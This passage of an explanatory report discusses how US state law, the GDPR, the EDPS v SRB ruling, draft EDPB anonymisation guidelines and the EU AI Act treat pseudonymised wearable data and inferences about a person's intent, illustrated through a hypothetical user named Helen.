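Helen lives in Minnesota, where a general privacy law took effect on 31 July 2025. It defines de-identified data similarly and requires consent for processing data about health conditions and precise locations. If a company uses profiling to help make a significant decision about her, such as one about housing, she can question the result, ask for the reasons and see the data used.

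Several states also protect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the nervous system. Each law has limits that matter for wearables.

| State | In force since | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Covers the data only if a company uses it, or means to use it, for identification |
| California | January 2025 | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | October 2025 | Excludes physical effects of neural activity, such as breathing rate |
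| Connecticut | July 2026 | Covers only the central nervous system |

In California, readings from a headset that measures brain activity would qualify, but an estimate of Helen's mood based on her heart rate would not, even if it revealed just as much. Other parts of California's privacy law could still protect the estimate.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about privacy, whatever kind of data is involved. Its staff wrote in July 2024 that hashing does not make data anonymous, because a hash can still be used to track a person or device over time. BetterHelp's hashed email addresses were an earlier example. By the same reasoning, an advertising ID or a code such as K-7291 is not anonymous. Staff posts don't bind the courts, but they indicate which claims the agency may challenge.

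### What EU law means by identifying someone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an organisation has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", by itself or by somebody else. Data can count as anonymous even if a small chance of identification remains. A method of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and work that the real risk is insignificant.

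The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains how it reads this test in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It says that identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. For example, an advertising company has identified a device's user if it follows the device from site to site under a code and chooses advertisements for it. This definition is broader than re-identification, and it covers many of the harms that can occur without a name.

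### EDPS v SRB

In September 2025, the EU's highest court considered a situation in which one organisation has the list that matches codes to names and another has only the coded records.

The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes instead of names. Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *Between nuance and caution* that Deloitte had no access to the identifying data and no way to link the comments to it.

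Some of the people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower court annulled that decision, and the EDPS appealed.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises three findings. An opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the comments were information about the people who wrote them. Pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The SRB's duty to disclose who would receive people's data arose when it collected the comments, and it could identify who wrote them, so it had to mention Deloitte even if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte.

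The court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back to it. The second finding helps companies that receive coded data, because they may have no duties under the GDPR to the people it describes. The third helps users, because a company can't keep a transfer of their data secret on the grounds that the recipient can't identify them.

### The regulators' guidance

Regulators took a stricter view before the ruling. In its January 2025 draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, the EDPB (2025) treated coded data as personal if someone could use additional information to attribute it to an individual. It was still finalising those guidelines in early 2026.

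Its draft on anonymisation, adopted on 7 July 2026, takes the ruling into account. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), it updates a 2014 opinion, and the public could comment until 30 October. The guidelines are not yet final, and a court could reject even the final version because it will be the regulators' interpretation of the law.

Under the draft, whether data is anonymous has to be assessed separately for each holder, with two exceptions. A contractor that processes data on a client's behalf must assess the data from the client's perspective, so a company can't make data anonymous by hiring someone who lacks the names. And if an organisation is likely to pass the data to someone who could identify the people in it, the data is personal for that organisation too.

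The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing a file:

- **No Record Isolation:** nobody's record contains a unique combination of values.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect a record with information about the same person from another source.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the file to draw a conclusion about a particular person that could affect them and that depends on the file's data about them, not just on general patterns.

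A file that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, the organisation has to examine whether the failure makes anyone identifiable. Most long records fail the first criterion, as the phone studies showed, but that alone doesn't prove that anyone can be identified.

The board also warns against assuming, as companies often do, that nobody has a motive to identify people, since motives are hard to prove and can change. Companies often point to contractual bans on re-identification too, but the board does not treat these as equivalent to a legal ban, because the parties can revise or ignore a contract. In Washington and Minnesota, by contrast, such contracts are part of the definition of de-identified data.

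Under the draft, anonymous data can become personal again as technology improves. The board expects AI agents in particular to cut the time and cost of identifying people, and recommends that organisations repeat their assessments periodically. An organisation that judged a set of chats anonymous in 2023 may reach a different conclusion today, because an agent can now try to identify the writers for a few dollars.

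### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under one proposed change to the GDPR, information would not have counted as personal data for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation or a later recipient could. The Commission would also have gained the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

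Supporters of the new definition wanted the law itself to give companies a clear rule. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued that it would write the approach of EDPS v SRB into the GDPR. The D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 countries, warned that dropping it would undermine one of the package's main aims. Supporters can also argue on practical grounds that a research institute that can't tell which record is Helen's can't show her that record or delete it when she asks.

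The EDPB and EDPS opposed the change, saying in a joint opinion that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not" (quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). They also objected to letting the Commission decide how far the GDPR reaches. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights group EDRi welcomed the removal of the revised definition from a draft by the EU's governments.

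The clause about later recipients seems the most serious problem. The regulators read the court's rulings to mean that an organisation must consider what its likely customers could do with the data. Under the proposed wording, a broker that sold phone locations without names could argue that the GDPR did not apply to it, even if its customers could easily identify the phones' owners. The rest of the new definition is much closer to the court's existing rulings.

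The governments disagreed in comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026) in March. Austria welcomed the existing definition, while Sweden asked for further work on a new one. On 21 October the Council, which represents the governments, adopted its negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before the institutions could negotiate, so the existing definition remains in force.

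### A year of heart rates and locations

Suppose a file contains a year of data on 10,000 people, with each person's average heart rate for every minute and precise location every few minutes, all dated and timed. The file is pseudonymised, and the organisation that collected the data keeps the list of names. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to different holders of the file.

| Holder | Rule | Does the file count as anonymous or de-identified? |
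|---|---|---|
| US hospital that lent patients the watches | HIPAA, Safe Harbor | No, because of the dates and locations |
| The same hospital | HIPAA, expert opinion | Possibly, for a trusted recipient on a secure system |
| US watch company | HIPAA | HIPAA doesn't apply |
| The same company | Washington's health-data act | No, because the locations reveal people's homes |
| EU watch company with the list of names | GDPR | No |
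| Contractor analysing the file for that company | GDPR | No, because the company can identify people |
| Independent EU research institute without the list | GDPR | Probably not, because of the locations |

The last row is closest to the facts of EDPS v SRB, but the institute can learn much more from this file than Deloitte could from the comments. In a very similar EDPB example, an app's location records show one user in the same residential building every night and the same commercial building every working day. Anyone can infer that person's home and work addresses, so the file fails the No Inference criterion.

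If the holder deletes the locations and dates and numbers the minutes from 1 to 525,600, a US hospital could probably release this version under Safe Harbor. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers doesn't include average heart rates, but it does include a "unique characteristic", and a regulator could decide that a year of average heart rates is one.

In the EU, whether the file is anonymous would depend on who received it. It might be anonymous for an institute with no other heart-rate data. But if some of the 10,000 people also sync their watches to a running app, the app's company could match the two sets of heart rates and identify its own customers, so the file would be personal data in that company's hands. It would also be personal data for the institute if the institute were likely to share it with the company.

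HIPAA can produce the same result only if the hospital actually knows that the recipient could make the match, or if an expert takes that recipient into account. Otherwise the file stays de-identified no matter who receives it. The US list is easier for a hospital to apply because a clerk can check it line by line. The EU test is closer to how identification works, but it requires the holder to predict what other people have and what they will do.

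### Is an inference personal data?

Anonymisation laws mostly concern data that a company has collected. An assistant also creates new information, such as an estimate that Helen still intends to race but has doubts.

Under the GDPR, an estimate of someone's intent is personal data if that person is identifiable, even if the estimate is wrong. The Court of Justice ruled in Nowak (2017) that personal data includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. Later rulings extended the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data to facts that can only be deduced. In 2022 the court applied them to the publication of a partner's name, which can reveal sexual orientation. In 2024 it applied them to online orders for pharmacy medicines, even though the customer might be buying for someone else. A levothyroxine order would therefore count as health data in the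 EU, even without a diagnosis attached.

A general pattern, such as the link between late-night steps and extraversion, isn't personal data, but when a company uses it to label a customer an extravert, that label is personal data. The EDPB makes the same distinction in its example of a bank that learns from anonymous records which borrowers tend to default, then applies the pattern to a new applicant. The old records can stay anonymous, but the bank must treat its prediction about the applicant as personal data.

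California's privacy law similarly lists inferences as personal information when a company draws them from other personal information to profile someone's preferences, behaviour or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers who ask for their data are entitled to see these inferences, including ones the company generated itself. HIPAA, by contrast, protects an inference about Helen's health only if a hospital, insurer or other organisation covered by the act holds it.

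These rights are harder to use for intentions than for ordinary facts. Helen can prove her birth date with a passport, but she can't easily prove that she never wanted to buy a new watch. The company could reply that its record is accurate because the model did make that estimate. Helen also has to know that the estimate exists before she can ask about it.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act directly regulates some inference of intent. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Its definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's because the data doesn't have to be capable of confirming who someone is, so a heart-rate trace could qualify even if it couldn't be used to identify anyone.

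The meaning of "intentions" is less clear. The examples in the act's introductory text, such as happiness, anger and embarrassment, are all emotions. The text excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. A system that used Helen's pulse and walking speed to infer that she wanted a faster bus would fit the wording of the definition, but a court might not apply it to something so ordinary.

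The rules depend on where and how an organisation uses the system.

| Use | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Any permitted emotion recognition | The organisation using it must tell the people exposed to it, with exceptions for law enforcement | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Any permitted emotion recognition | High-risk, with duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight | Originally 2 August 2026, postponed to 2 December 2027 |

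The postponement is part of a separate set of changes to the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026, and they keep the law's main provisions.

The ban mentions only emotions, although the definition also includes intentions. An employer who used staff heart rates to detect anger would clearly break it. The ban less clearly covers an employer who used the same data to predict who was about to resign, though that system would at least be high-risk.

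The act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It classes lie detectors and similar tools for border authorities as high-risk but does not ban them, so a successor to iBorderCtrl could be legal if it met the requirements for high-risk systems.

Intent inferred from messages alone falls outside the definition of emotion recognition, because the content of a message is not biometric data. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, software that infers a writer's emotions from the rhythm of typing uses biometric data, but software that infers them from the words does not. Similarly, an assistant that detects doubt in Helen's voice falls within the definition, but one that infers it from her message "Is the race on Saturday a bad idea?" does not.

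This leaves fewer specific rules for the more revealing kind of data. At the bus stop, Helen's calendar was a much better sign than her pulse of whether she was late. The GDPR applies to both kinds of data, and the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies whatever data a system uses. But the act's duties for emotion recognition don't apply to a company that infers intentions only from calendars and chats.
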